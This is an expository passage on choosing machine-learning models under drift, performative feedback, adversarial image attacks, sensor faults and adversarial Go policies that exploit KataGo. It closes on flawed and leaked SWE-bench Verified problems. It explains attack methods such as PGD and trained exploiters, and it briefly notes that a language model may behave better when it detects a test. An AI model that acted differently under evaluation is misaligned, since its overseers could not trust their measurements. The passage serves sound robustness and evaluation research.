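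Replacement also costs money, so a developer may want to select a policy for when to intervene. Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, compared such policies on 1.35 million loans from 2007 to 2018. They charged 5 units for retraining a model and 1 unit for recalibration, which adjusts the predicted probabilities without changing how the model ranks borrowers. Retraining every year from 2010 to 2018 costs 45 units. They report that intervening only when drift passed set thresholds cut this cost by about 73%. The model's reliability also varied less from year to year under this policy, with only a modest loss in AUC.

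They define volatility as the average yearly change in AUC plus the average yearly change in calibration error. This measure has the same flaw as the measure of ageing on which maximin did well, because a model that is equally bad every year has no volatility. The main version also counts improvements as instability, although they define another version that counts only declines.

The way they chose the policy is a bigger problem. They took the candidate drift thresholds from the drift observed between 2010 and 2018, compared 23 distinct policies over those same years, and picked the one with the lowest volatility within a cost limit. A lender in 2010 could not have done this, because the selection used information from the future, as random splits do in malware research. The saving of 73% therefore shows what a well-chosen policy could have achieved, and may be too optimistic for a policy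 chosen in advance. A fairer test would choose the thresholds on the years up to 2014, say, and report results for later years.

### Drift that the model causes

The choice of model often affects how the data change, and the backtests and replays above don't account for this. Rahman and Tabassum list feedback from model-driven decisions among the causes of shift in lending, and such feedback occurs wherever people act on predictions. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a general theory of the problem. A prediction is performative if making it changes the outcome it is about.

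A navigation app that predicts a long average delay on a road can shorten that delay, because drivers avoid the road. If a prediction of $\theta$ minutes leads to an actual average delay of $30 - 0.5\,\theta$ minutes, an app that starts by predicting 30 minutes observes 15. After retraining, it predicts 15 and observes 22.5. If it retrains after every observation, its predictions settle at 20 minutes, where prediction and outcome agree. Perdomo and colleagues call a model *performatively stable* if it is the best model for the data that its own deployment produces, so that retraining leaves it unchanged.

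Retraining doesn't always reach such a point. If drivers react more strongly and the actual delay is $44 - 1.2\,\theta$, the stable prediction is still 20 minutes. But an app that starts by predicting 25 minutes will predict 14 after retraining, then 27.2, then 11.4, and the swings keep growing. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex and the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. For the squared loss in this example, the response is weak enough when an extra minute of predicted delay changes the actual delay by less than a minute.

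A drift alarm would go off after each of these retrainings, and each new model would beat the old one on the latest data. Performative drift can make a comparison between a current model and a challenger misleading in the same way. Suppose a lender has two models, and applicants adapt to whichever one is in use. All the error rates in this example are invented.

| Error rate | On data collected while A is in use | On data collected while B is in use |
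|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 12% |
| Model B | 8% | 14% |

While A is in use, B looks better by two points, so the lender switches and the error rate rises from 10% to 14%. On the new data A looks better, so the lender switches back. Each decision follows correctly from a fresh, labelled and time-ordered validation set, but the lender never makes the comparison that matters, between A's error on the data A produces and B's error on the data B produces ($R_{Q(f)}(f)$ for each model $f$).

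To measure them, the lender has to put both models into use, for example in different regions. A trial on 1% of applicants may not be enough, because few people will change their behaviour in response to a model that is rarely used. A stable model need not be the best choice. Another model may have a lower error on the data that its own use produces, and retraining alone gives the lender no reason to try it.

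A model's predictions can also change the labels used to retrain it. If an alert from a sepsis model leads to treatment that prevents the illness, the hospital's records will show a false alarm, and a model retrained on those records will learn not to flag similar patients.

The malware results are open to the same objection. Pendlebury and colleagues tested their copies of Drebin and the other detectors on archived apps. The malware writers were trying to get past whatever protection phones had at the time and had no reason to study these copies. If one of the detectors had protected millions of phones, malware writers would have worked to evade it, and its monthly scores could have fallen faster than they did in the backtest.

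## Choosing image classifiers and forecasters by their performance on disturbed inputs

An attacker can take a picture that an image classifier gets right and alter every pixel, by an amount too small for a person to notice, so that the classifier confidently gives a wrong answer. The altered picture is an *adversarial example*. A classifier's *robust accuracy* is its accuracy when someone attacks every test picture in this way, and its *robust error* is the share it then gets wrong. Both depend on how much the attacker may change. A common limit for the small photographs of CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which lets each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, change by at most 8.

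### Features that predict well but are easy to alter

Ordinary training favours anything that predicts the label, including patterns too faint for people to see. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that adversarial examples exploit such patterns. Take two classes with labels $y = -1$ and $y = 1$. Let $g(x)$ be a feature, meaning a number computed from the picture $x$, and let $\Delta$ be the set of changes the attacker may make. Then

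$$\text{useful:}\quad E_P[\,y\,g(x)\,] > 0 \qquad\qquad \text{robustly useful:}\quad E_P\Big[\min_{\delta \in \Delta} y\,g(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

A feature that is useful but not robustly useful predicts the label on clean images, including ones the model hasn't seen, but an attacker can alter an image so that the feature indicates the wrong label. A validation score on clean images can't reveal this weakness.

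To test this explanation, Ilyas and colleagues gave each CIFAR-10 training picture a random target class, altered the picture slightly so that an ordinary network put it in that class, and relabelled it to match. To a person, most of the new labels look wrong, such as a dog labelled as a ship. A new network trained only on these pictures still classified 63.3% of normal test pictures correctly, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the originals and 10% for guessing. In a harder version, all pictures of a class got the same wrong label, so anything the network learned from the visible content would lower its test score, but it still reached 43.7%. The small alterations must therefore contain information that predicts the class.

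*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) shows that features shared across networks don't explain every adversarial example. The researchers attacked one network and checked whether four others, trained identically from different seeds, changed their answers too. An attack that also fools the others has altered a feature that all the networks use. Otherwise, it has exploited a weakness specific to one network's weights, which Crawford and colleagues call an adversarial bug. Many of the successful small attacks were bugs, while larger ones mostly altered shared features. Bugs are also fragile. Random crops, rotations and colour changes restored the correct answer for 86% of the examples designed not to fool the other networks, compared with under 5% for ordinary attacks.

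A developer who switches to a network trained from another seed will probably defeat a stored attack that relied on a bug in the first network, though the new network will have bugs of its own. Switching does little against an attack on a feature that both networks share.

### Adversarial training

The standard defence is to attack the network while it learns. *Adversarial training* looks for weights $\theta$ that solve

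$$\min_{\theta} \sum_{i} \max_{\delta \in \Delta} \text{loss}(f_\theta(x_i + \delta),\, y_i)$$

In the inner maximum, the attacker finds the permitted change to each training picture $x_i$ that raises the loss most. The developer then looks for weights that keep the total loss low even after the attacker has changed every picture this way, which is the outer minimum.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it, usually by *projected gradient descent* (PGD). The attack starts from a small random change and repeats the step

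$$\delta \leftarrow \text{clip}\big(\delta + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x\, \text{loss}(f_\theta(x+\delta), y)),\; -\epsilon,\; \epsilon\big)$$

The gradient shows whether raising or lowering each colour value would increase the loss. The attack moves every value by $\alpha$ in the direction that increases the loss, then limits each value's total change to $\epsilon$. Ten such steps add ten gradient computations to each update of the weights.

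This is a worst-case rule applied to single pictures instead of whole conditions. It takes the loss on each picture under the worst change to that picture, then adds up these losses.

### Does robust accuracy cost clean accuracy?

Adversarially trained networks usually have lower clean accuracy than ordinary ones. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, found that adversarial training could raise clean accuracy when training examples were scarce, especially with handwritten digits, but lowered it with full datasets. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet models and found that smaller changes to an image could fool the more accurate ones. According to one of its fitted curves, fooling a model with 80% accuracy takes about a third of the change needed to fool one with 60%.

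Tsipras and colleagues constructed a problem in which this conflict is unavoidable. One strong feature equals the label, −1 or 1, in 95% of cases. Each of, say, 10,000 weak features has a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.03 in the direction of the label, so a single weak feature is right only 51% of the time. The average of the weak features has the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.01. Its mean is therefore three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, and the average is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can move each feature by 0.06 can shift that mean from 0.03 to −0.03, which makes the average wrong 99.9% of the time, but a change of 0.06 is far too small to flip the strong feature.

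No cleverer classifier escapes. Take 1,000 inputs. In 50 of them, the strong feature points to the wrong class. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy makes at most ten errors, so it must side with the weak features in at least 40 of those 50. The attacker now reverses the weak features in the other 950. These inputs look just like the 50 did, with the strong feature pointing one way and the weak features the other, so the classifier again sides with the weak features at least 80% of the time. This time it is wrong. It can be right on at most 190 inputs, a robust accuracy of 19%. In general, if the strong feature is right with probability $p$,

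$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,(1 - \text{clean accuracy})$$

A classifier that uses only the strong feature scores 95% with or without the attack, and the clean rule would reject it.

The problem above arises only when classes overlap. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue from measurements of four image datasets that classes of real pictures are well separated. In CIFAR-10, any two training pictures with different labels differ by at least 0.212 in some colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1. Attacks are usually limited to changing each value by 0.031, about a seventh of that. The separation was smallest relative to the attack limit for photographs of house numbers, where it was about three times the limit after the researchers set aside three faulty examples.

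If every two classes are at least $2r$ apart, a classifier that assigns each picture to the nearest class withstands any change smaller than $r$, because the altered picture is still less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from every other. Perfect clean and robust accuracy are therefore possible together. The proof doesn't show how to train such a classifier, though. Finding the nearest class requires comparing a picture with every picture each class could contain, and a developer has only a sample of those. Yang and colleagues attribute the observed conflict between clean and robust accuracy to current training methods, noting that robust networks do much worse on test pictures than on training pictures. Adding dropout to two of these methods narrowed that gap and raised both clean and robust accuracy.

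I find the reply convincing about what is possible, but less convincing about what a developer can achieve today. Ilyas and colleagues describe a setting in which a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, but ordinary training finds one that is perfectly accurate and not robust. The two classifiers score equally on clean inputs, so this is a case of underspecification. Whether or not accuracy and robustness conflict, a developer who expects attacks has to measure robust accuracy directly.

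### Robust overfitting and the choice of checkpoint

The point in training at which robustness is measured turned out to matter as much as the algorithm. In ordinary deep learning, test performance tends to keep improving, so developers train for as long as they can. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) showed that this habit does serious harm in adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, robust test error fell to 43.2% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, at 100 passes through the data, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training. The loss on attacked training pictures kept falling throughout, so developers could not have detected the problem from it.

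They call this *robust overfitting* and found it on every dataset they tried. The table gives robust test error in percent, with a limit of 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for the others.

| Dataset | Best checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 39.0 | 45.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.2 | 51.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.9 | 78.6 |
| ImageNet | 62.7 | 85.5 |

For the ImageNet row, the researchers continued training published robust networks. Smoother learning-rate schedules did not prevent the rise. Larger networks had lower robust error but also overfitted.

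The results in the middle column are slightly too good because the checkpoints were chosen by their test scores. Rice and colleagues therefore held out 1,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures, attacked them throughout training, and kept the checkpoint with the lowest robust error. With a smaller network, this gave a test error of 46.9%, against 46.7% for the best checkpoint in hindsight. The 1,000 pictures were enough even though a robust error near 47% has a standard error of about 1.6 points on a sample that size. Checkpoints from one run probably fail on many of the same pictures, which makes the comparison between them more precise than either measurement alone.

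The same choice accounts for most of the field's apparent progress at the time. TRADES, an algorithm that balances clean and robust error in its loss, had a published robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10, which researchers regarded as a substantial improvement on plain adversarial training. Rice and colleagues trained both methods to the end.

| Training method | Best checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|
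| Plain adversarial training | 43.2 | 51.4 |
| TRADES, as reproduced | 44.1 | 50.6 |

TRADES seems to gain eight points when its published result is compared with the final checkpoint of plain adversarial training, but the two methods are within a point of each other at the same stage of training. Rice and colleagues conclude that choosing the checkpoint matches virtually all the recent algorithmic improvements. The apparent difference between training methods was partly due to when training stopped, as in the experiments of Idrissi and colleagues on worst-group accuracy.

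Other remedies for overfitting did not remove the need to choose a checkpoint. Penalties on large weights and two ways of altering the training pictures left errors of 48.8% to 55.2% at the end of training. Adding unlabelled pictures, with labels guessed by an ordinary classifier, lowered the best checkpoint's error to 40.2%, but the error fluctuated so much from one checkpoint to the next that the final ones averaged 47.1%.

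These numbers are from 2020. For a 2026 study, Crawford and colleagues adversarially trained a network that reached 61.6% robust accuracy (38.4% error) on CIFAR-10 at the same limit. They wanted a typical robust network to study and were not trying to set a record.

### How a weak attack misleads validation

An attack that fails to fool a network doesn't prove that no attack can. Whatever change $\delta'$ the attack finds,

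$$\text{loss}(f(x+\delta'), y) \le \max_{\delta \in \Delta} \text{loss}(f(x+\delta), y)$$

so measured robustness is always an upper limit on the real thing. That would be harmless for selection if the measurement flattered every candidate equally, but it flatters some far more than others. Suppose a network rounds its input to a few coarse levels before classifying it. A tiny change to a pixel then usually changes nothing, the gradient is zero, and PGD has no direction to move in. The network appears robust, although an attacker who replaces the rounding with a smooth approximation may find adversarial examples easily. With invented numbers, this network might score 80% under PGD and 5% under the better attack, while an honestly robust one scores 60% and 55%. Validation with PGD alone would choose the wrong network.

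Stronger attacks have often broken published defences. Rice and colleagues list several, including some that had worked only by hiding the gradient. Even a routine difference between two versions of the PGD attack can change measured error by about as much as a published improvement. The version Rice and colleagues used was slightly more effective than the one used to evaluate TRADES. It raised the error of plain adversarial training from 42.3% to 43.2% and that of TRADES from 43.4% to 45.0%, which widened the gap from 1.1 points to 1.8.

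Robust accuracy also depends on the permitted size of the change. Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the CIFAR-10 training set to contain mainly the features a robust network uses, and reported that ordinary training on it gave good robust accuracy. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment and allowed changes of up to 8/255, robust accuracy was 2.0%.

A developer can test each candidate model with several attacks, including one designed around that model's defence. Certification methods instead try to prove that no permitted change to an input can alter the model's answer. They never overstate robustness, but they are hard to apply to large networks and may fail to certify a network that is robust.

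### Forecasters with faulty sensors

Most disturbances arise without an attacker. In *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026) studied models that predict the next hours of a physical process from the last 96 hours of sensor readings. They used data on air pollution in Beijing, a wind turbine, an electricity transformer and freeway traffic around San Francisco. They injected eight simulated faults into the test inputs, one at a time. Four distort the recorded values (an offset, a weakened signal, noise and spikes), two distort the timing, one freezes some sensors at their last reading, and one blanks out all sensors for a while. They left the values to be predicted unchanged.

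For each of the eight faults, they drew the severity at random between zero and the strongest setting and averaged the squared error. A model's *worst-fault error* is the highest of these eight averages. Its *degradation* is that error divided by its clean error.

Degradation alone is a poor basis for choosing a model. On the traffic data, a rule that repeats the previous day's readings has a degradation of 1.21, while PatchTST, a transformer network, has 1.68. But the rule's error on clean inputs is almost three times PatchTST's, so PatchTST's worst error is still half the rule's worst (0.76 against 1.54). The measures of ageing and volatility used for drifting data had the same flaw.

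The next table compares the model with the lowest clean error and the one with the lowest worst-fault error. GRU is a recurrent network, ModernTCN is a convolutional network and DLinear is a linear model. Each cell gives the clean error, then the worst-fault error.

| Data | Best by clean error | Best by worst-fault error |
|---|---|---|
| Air pollution | GRU: 0.281, 0.352 | GRU: 0.281, 0.352 |
| Wind turbine | ModernTCN: 0.336, 0.397 | GRU: 0.346, 0.368 |
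| Transformer | PatchTST: 0.431, 0.566 | DLinear: 0.438, 0.548 |
| Traffic | PatchTST: 0.453, 0.759 | ModernTCN: 0.575, 0.728 |

The two rules disagree on three of the four datasets, and the worst-case rule is not always the better one to follow. On the traffic data, ModernTCN's error is 0.031 lower than the other model's when readings are missing, which is the worst fault for both, but 0.122 higher when the sensors work. Its average error is lower only if readings are missing more than about 80% of the time. On the transformer data, DLinear has the lower average error if sensors are stuck more than about 28% of the time. On the turbine data, GRU does if noise is present more than about a quarter of the time, though the threshold may be lower.

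Which model does best also depends on how severe the faults are. When Windmann and colleagues made mild faults more common, PatchTST had the lowest worst-fault error on the traffic data as well, and the result on the turbine data reversed by a margin of about 0.001.

### Replacing the clean rule with a worst-fault rule

Windmann and colleagues also tested seven methods for making forecasters more robust. Each method has settings to tune, and in the main experiment they picked the variant with the lowest error on clean validation data, arguing that a developer doesn't know in advance which fault will occur. They then chose again from the same trained variants, this time picking the one with the lowest worst-fault error on disturbed validation data.

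It changed in 18 of 28 searches, one for each method on each dataset, but the main conclusions held. The researchers examined three methods closely: adversarial training, ensembles (averaging several models) and RevIN, which rescales each input window by its own mean and spread. For each method and dataset, they checked whether the method raised or lowered degradation compared with the same forecaster without it. The direction of the effect was the same under both rules in 10 of 12 cases, and in the other two the effect was close to zero under either rule.

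Results can agree in sign but differ greatly in size, and the biggest differences were in methods outside those twelve cases. The table shows the average change in degradation each method caused, where negative is better.

| Method and data | Clean rule | Worst-fault rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, air pollution | +0.007 | −0.011 |
| Adversarial training, traffic | +0.023 | −0.001 |
| Adaptive robust loss, wind turbine | +0.144 | +0.069 |
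| Randomised training, wind turbine | −0.036 | −0.081 |
| Fault augmentation, air pollution | −0.039 | −0.090 |
| Fault augmentation, traffic | −0.025 | −0.065 |

Fault augmentation trains the forecaster on seven other kinds of simulated fault. On the traffic data, choosing its variant by worst-fault error more than doubled its benefit, but on the transformer data this selection rule made little difference for any method. Averaged over the methods, the rule did not raise error on clean inputs in any dataset.

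A developer who only wants to know whether ensembles help can therefore rely on clean validation data, at least on these data sets. A developer who has already chosen fault augmentation and needs to pick a variant to deploy has more to gain from disturbed validation data. The size of that gain is uncertain because it was measured with a single training seed, and in the main experiment the effect of fault augmentation on the air pollution data changed sign between seeds. The validation faults were also the same kinds as the test faults, an advantage developers may not have in a real deployment.

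The rule can matter more when the developer is choosing between methods. On the traffic data, RevIN lowered clean error by 0.063 on average, more than any other method, but raised worst-fault error by 0.071. Ensembles lowered clean error by only 0.017, but they also lowered worst-fault error by 0.037. Clean validation would therefore favour RevIN over ensembles, even though ensembles did better under the worst fault.

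### From one disturbance to another

Robustness to one disturbance often did not carry over to another. Adversarial training prepares a forecaster for small, harmful changes to its readings, which are very different from gaps in them. It reduced degradation by 0.136 on the air pollution data and 0.059 on the wind turbine data, where distorted values did the most damage. It made no difference on the transformer data, where stuck and missing readings were the main problem, and it increased degradation by 0.023 on the traffic data, where missing readings did the most damage. Worst-fault error on the traffic data still fell slightly, but only because the forecasters had become more accurate on clean data.

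Image classifiers have the same limitation, as D'Amour and colleagues found with pixelation and contrast. A limit of 8/255 also excludes many changes that a person would barely notice. Moving a photograph one pixel to the right can change the colour values along a sharp edge by 100 or more, so a network trained to withstand changes of 8 may not withstand the shift. Tsipras and colleagues note that the right set of changes depends on the application, and that other researchers have studied rotations, shifts and smooth distortions.

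Windmann and colleagues recommend screening out fragile forecasters with simulated faults, then testing the rest on faults recorded in the system where the model will run. Their simulations do not estimate how often each fault occurs and never combine two faults.

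## A superhuman Go program beaten by opponents trained to exploit it

A test with simulated faults or altered pixels covers only the disturbances the tester chose. In the board game Go, an opponent may play any legal move, and researchers can train a program to find the most damaging ones. Players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid of points, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it.

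KataGo, a free program published in 2019, plays Go far better than any human. Many players, including professionals, practise against it and use it to analyse games. Given a position, its neural network outputs a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. A tree search then uses these outputs to explore how the game might continue. Programmers measure the amount of search in *visits*, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

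### Opponents that play as KataGo does

KataGo learns by playing against itself, which is called *self-play*. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities match the moves the search rated best and its estimated chance of winning matches the game's result. The improved network then plays the next games.

In principle, self-play should produce a robust player. If one side finds a weakness, the other side loses games because of it, so training should remove the weakness. Idealised versions of self-play provably converge to a strategy that no opponent can beat more than half the time.

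KataGo trains against an opponent that evaluates every position as it does. If the network wrongly evaluates some type of group as safe, neither side tries to capture such groups, so the error rarely decides a game and training is unlikely to correct it. Self-play games are therefore a training distribution like any other, and an opponent with a different style can lead KataGo into positions outside it.

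### Training an adversary against a frozen copy

Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained opponents, called adversaries, to exploit the Go program KataGo in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). An adversary plays against a frozen copy of KataGo and trains only on its own moves, so that it learns to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When the adversary's search reaches KataGo's turn, it runs KataGo's network to predict the likely reply. The attacker must therefore be able to run the network on any position, but doesn't need to see its weights.

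The adversary started with random weights and would have lost every game against the full program, so the researchers first trained it against an early, weak version of KataGo. They moved on to a later version whenever the adversary won often enough, and finally increased KataGo's search in stages.

The researchers' first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, by getting KataGo to pass too early and end the game. This result is less impressive than it sounds because it depends on the scoring rules for computer Go, under which a player can lose a large territory because of a few hopeless enemy stones that human players would normally agree to remove. When the researchers stopped KataGo from passing early, the adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

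They then repeated the training against the patched program. The second adversary won without the passing trick, and it also beat the unpatched KataGo.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is superhuman above 128 visits. At 10 million visits, it needs more than an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

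The adversary wins by building a small group that looks dead and letting KataGo surround it with a closed ring of stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. For much of the game, KataGo could save the ring with moves that someone who has played for a few months might find. But its network typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, often until one move before the capture. KataGo's creator, David Wu, suggested that programs like his have trouble judging groups that loop back on themselves because such groups are normally very rare.

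The adversary is a poor Go player. A novice on the research team beat it, and after more than 2,300 games on the public server KGS it ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's level. A human can also use its strategy without a computer. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned it from the adversary's games and won 14 out of 15 against a version of KataGo that was then the strongest program available on KGS. Pelrine also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, a handicap that would let a human professional win practically every game against anyone.

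The weakness extends beyond KataGo. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other Go programs that the best humans almost never beat.

### Elo rating and exploitability

Go players usually compare strength by *Elo rating*, a number fitted to a player's results against a pool of opponents. If A has rating $R_A$ and B has rating $R_B$, the predicted probability that A wins is

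$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

A lead of 400 Elo points predicts a win rate of 91%. If everyone in the pool plays everyone else equally often, ranking by Elo gives the same order as ranking by average win rate.

*Exploitability* depends on the most damaging opponent instead. Let $W(\pi', \pi)$ be the probability that player $\pi'$ beats player $\pi$ when they draw lots for who moves first. Then

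$$\text{exploitability}(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} W(\pi', \pi) - \frac{1}{2}$$

where the maximum runs over all possible opponents. A perfect player has an exploitability of 0, and one that some opponent always beats has an exploitability of 50 points.

The two measures can rank players in opposite orders when the players' results form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. In this invented example, each row gives a player's win rates in percent.

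| Player | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against D | Average | Exploitability within this pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 85 | 85 | 5 | 58.3 | 45 points |
| B | 15 | – | 50 | 80 | 48.3 | 35 points |
| C | 15 | 50 | – | 80 | 48.3 | 35 points |
| D | 95 | 20 | 20 | – | 45.0 | 30 points |

Player A has the best average and is also the most exploitable. No set of Elo ratings can describe these results, because D would have to be rated above A, A above B, and B above D.

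The real case is just as inconsistent. Wang and colleagues estimate KataGo's rating at about 4,500 with 512 visits, compared with 3,845 for the best human at the time. An adversary that wins 97.3% of games against an even stronger KataGo should be rated above 5,100 by the Elo formula, but it plays like a beginner. The researchers acknowledge that their estimate for KataGo assumes that results do not form such cycles.

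Choosing a program by Elo is a form of the average rule in which the conditions are opponents. The worst-case rule would choose the least exploitable program if it were applied to every possible opponent, including those nobody has trained yet.

### Three defences and their new attackers

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three ways to protect a Go program. They trained new adversaries against each defended program instead of relying on the old one.

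The first defence was already part of KataGo's training. From December 2022, its developers started 0.08% of self-play games from positions where the ring attack was under way, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but Tseng and colleagues trained a new one that won with a slightly different ring. Another adversary used the unrelated "gift" attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and the rule against repeating a position then prevents it from recapturing in time.

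The second defence repeated this process nine times. In each round, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest adversary, mixing those games with self-play, and then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. The final network could beat the adversaries from all earlier rounds.

The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. A convolutional network builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, and Wu had proposed that this might make large rings hard to judge. A vision transformer can relate distant points directly. Tseng and colleagues trained one from scratch by self-play, and it reached the level of top human players at 32,768 visits.

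| Defended program | New attacker | Attacker's win rate, with the program's visits per move |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on attack positions, December 2023 | Gift attack | 91% (512) |
| Trained on attack positions, December 2023 | Ring attack | 65% (4,096), 27% (65,536) |
| Trained on attack positions, May 2024 | Ring attack | 75% (4,096), 56% (65,536) |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring attack, continued from the earlier rounds | 59% (4,096), 42% (65,536) |
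| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring attack, without access to the earlier rounds | 81% (512), 4% (4,096) |
| Vision transformer | Ring attack | 78% (65,536) |

None of the defences had withstood a newly trained attacker when Tseng and colleagues revised their paper in January 2025. The defences did make attacks harder, since the original adversary had won 97% of games at 4,096 visits. But the nine rounds of training seem to have weakened the network, because the undefended KataGo from 2022 beat it in 66% of games at 4,096 visits each. A developer who selects by Elo would reject the defended network over that difference of about 115 points.

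The transformer's result rules out convolution as the sole cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining cause, but they did not test a strong program trained without it. They mention methods that train a population of different players as a possible remedy.

Over the nine rounds, training adversaries to find new attacks took about 18 times as much computation as training defenders against known ones. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work, but it would require a faster way to produce them. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one possible tool, MADRID, which needs no training and searches for varied situations in which a game-playing agent does badly.

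### Strength and vulnerability during training

Tseng and colleagues also tested the original adversary against checkpoints of the transformer and of a small convolutional network. In both cases, more training made the program stronger but also more vulnerable to this adversary. A developer who picked the strongest checkpoint would therefore have picked one of the most vulnerable to the ring attack.

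A developer can't assume that either a stronger or a weaker program is harder to exploit, because as KataGo grew stronger, it lost some weaknesses but kept or gained others. Wang and colleagues found that an adversary trained against one version often did worse against others, which suggests that each version has its own weaknesses. A version from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, playing without search, lost every game to a program that made random legal moves. The much stronger 2022 version resisted that attack better.

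### When an attack fails

Nobody can try every possible opponent, so the best win rate of any adversary gives only a lower bound on a Go program's exploitability. For the 2022 KataGo at 4,096 visits, the bound is about 47 points out of a possible 50, so it is almost certainly highly exploitable. A low bound is much harder to interpret because, as with image classifiers, the attack may have been too weak.

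KataGo's developers added positions from the two attacks on the December version to the training data for the May 2024 version. The earlier ring attacker's win rate then fell from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits, but the next attacker won 75% of its games. Testing only known attackers would have made the problem look nearly solved.

In the nine rounds of attack and defence, the adversaries trained in rounds five, six and eight did poorly against the networks they were meant to beat, so those networks looked like the safest of the nine. But the last adversary beat all nine networks, even at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues think the three weak adversaries had got stuck during training. Selecting the network with the lowest measured exploitability would have meant choosing it because its attacker was weak.

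Training an attacker for longer is unreliable because its progress is hard to predict. Wang's original adversary improved little for several hundred GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor), then suddenly found a strategy that worked against KataGo when KataGo used a lot of search. For a fair comparison, each candidate should face several attackers trained from different starting points with equal budgets, and be judged on its results against the most successful one.

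Tseng and colleagues also propose measuring how much computation an attacker needs to win a given share of games. This is useful if attackers have limited resources, but an estimate based on a known attack may be too high, because another attack might need less computation.

### How often such opponents appear

Hardly anyone plays like these adversaries. Players had used KataGo for years before the attack, and Wang and colleagues know of no earlier case in which someone exploited these weaknesses. For analysing ordinary games, the program with the highest Elo rating is still the sensible choice, so the 2022 KataGo would serve better than the weaker network that went through nine rounds of defence.

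The invented pool supports this view. Suppose a developer has to choose between players A and B, and the opponents will be a mixture of C and D. A wins more games than B unless D is the opponent in more than about 32% of them.

As with other adversarial pressure, though, exploiters can become more common once a weakness is known. After Wang and colleagues published the ring attack, other people used it to beat several top Go programs. Training the first adversary took a lot of computation, but a good player can copy its strategy without any. An attack developed on a public program may also work on a private one.

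In a tournament with prize money, one opponent who knows the ring attack can use it in every game, so a developer entering a program should give far more weight to its worst known result than to its Elo rating.

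## Language models and agents: benchmark scores and performance in use

A benchmark score summarises a language model's results on a fixed set of tasks, much as an Elo rating summarises a Go program's results against ordinary opponents. Companies use benchmark scores to choose models for writing code, answering customers or running *agents*. An agent is a language model inside a program called a *harness*, or scaffold. The harness carries out the actions the model proposes, such as editing a file or searching the web, and feeds the results back to the model until the task is done.

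A benchmark score can mislead for several reasons. The tests may be faulty, or their answers may have leaked into the training data. The same model may score very differently with a different harness. An average over one run per task doesn't show whether an agent would succeed at the same task twice. A model may also behave better when it detects that it is being tested than it does in use.

### Faulty tests and leaked answers

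SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a project's code and a report of something wrong with it (an *issue*), and writes a change to the code (a *patch*). An automatic grader then runs tests the model hasn't seen. OpenAI assembled the set in 2024, after three engineers had reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems. It became a standard measure of coding ability.

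OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and explained why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). At least six engineers had reviewed each of 138 problems that an older OpenAI model, o3, did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these, or about 82 problems, which is 16% of the whole benchmark. The share of flawed problems among the other 362 is probably much lower, since o3 could solve them.

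In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct patch didn't need. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the problem description, so a patch that fixed the problem under any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that were not in the description. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests for that problem came from a patch that had fixed three faults.

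A model that solved every problem except the 82 flawed ones would score about 84%. The best published score was then 80.9%, apparently close to that limit, but GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't specify. The model's written reasoning included the fact that the project had added this parameter around version 4.1, which it had evidently learned in training. If GPT-5.2 solved all 31 problems this way, leaked information added 6.2 points to its score, slightly more than the best score had risen in the previous six months.

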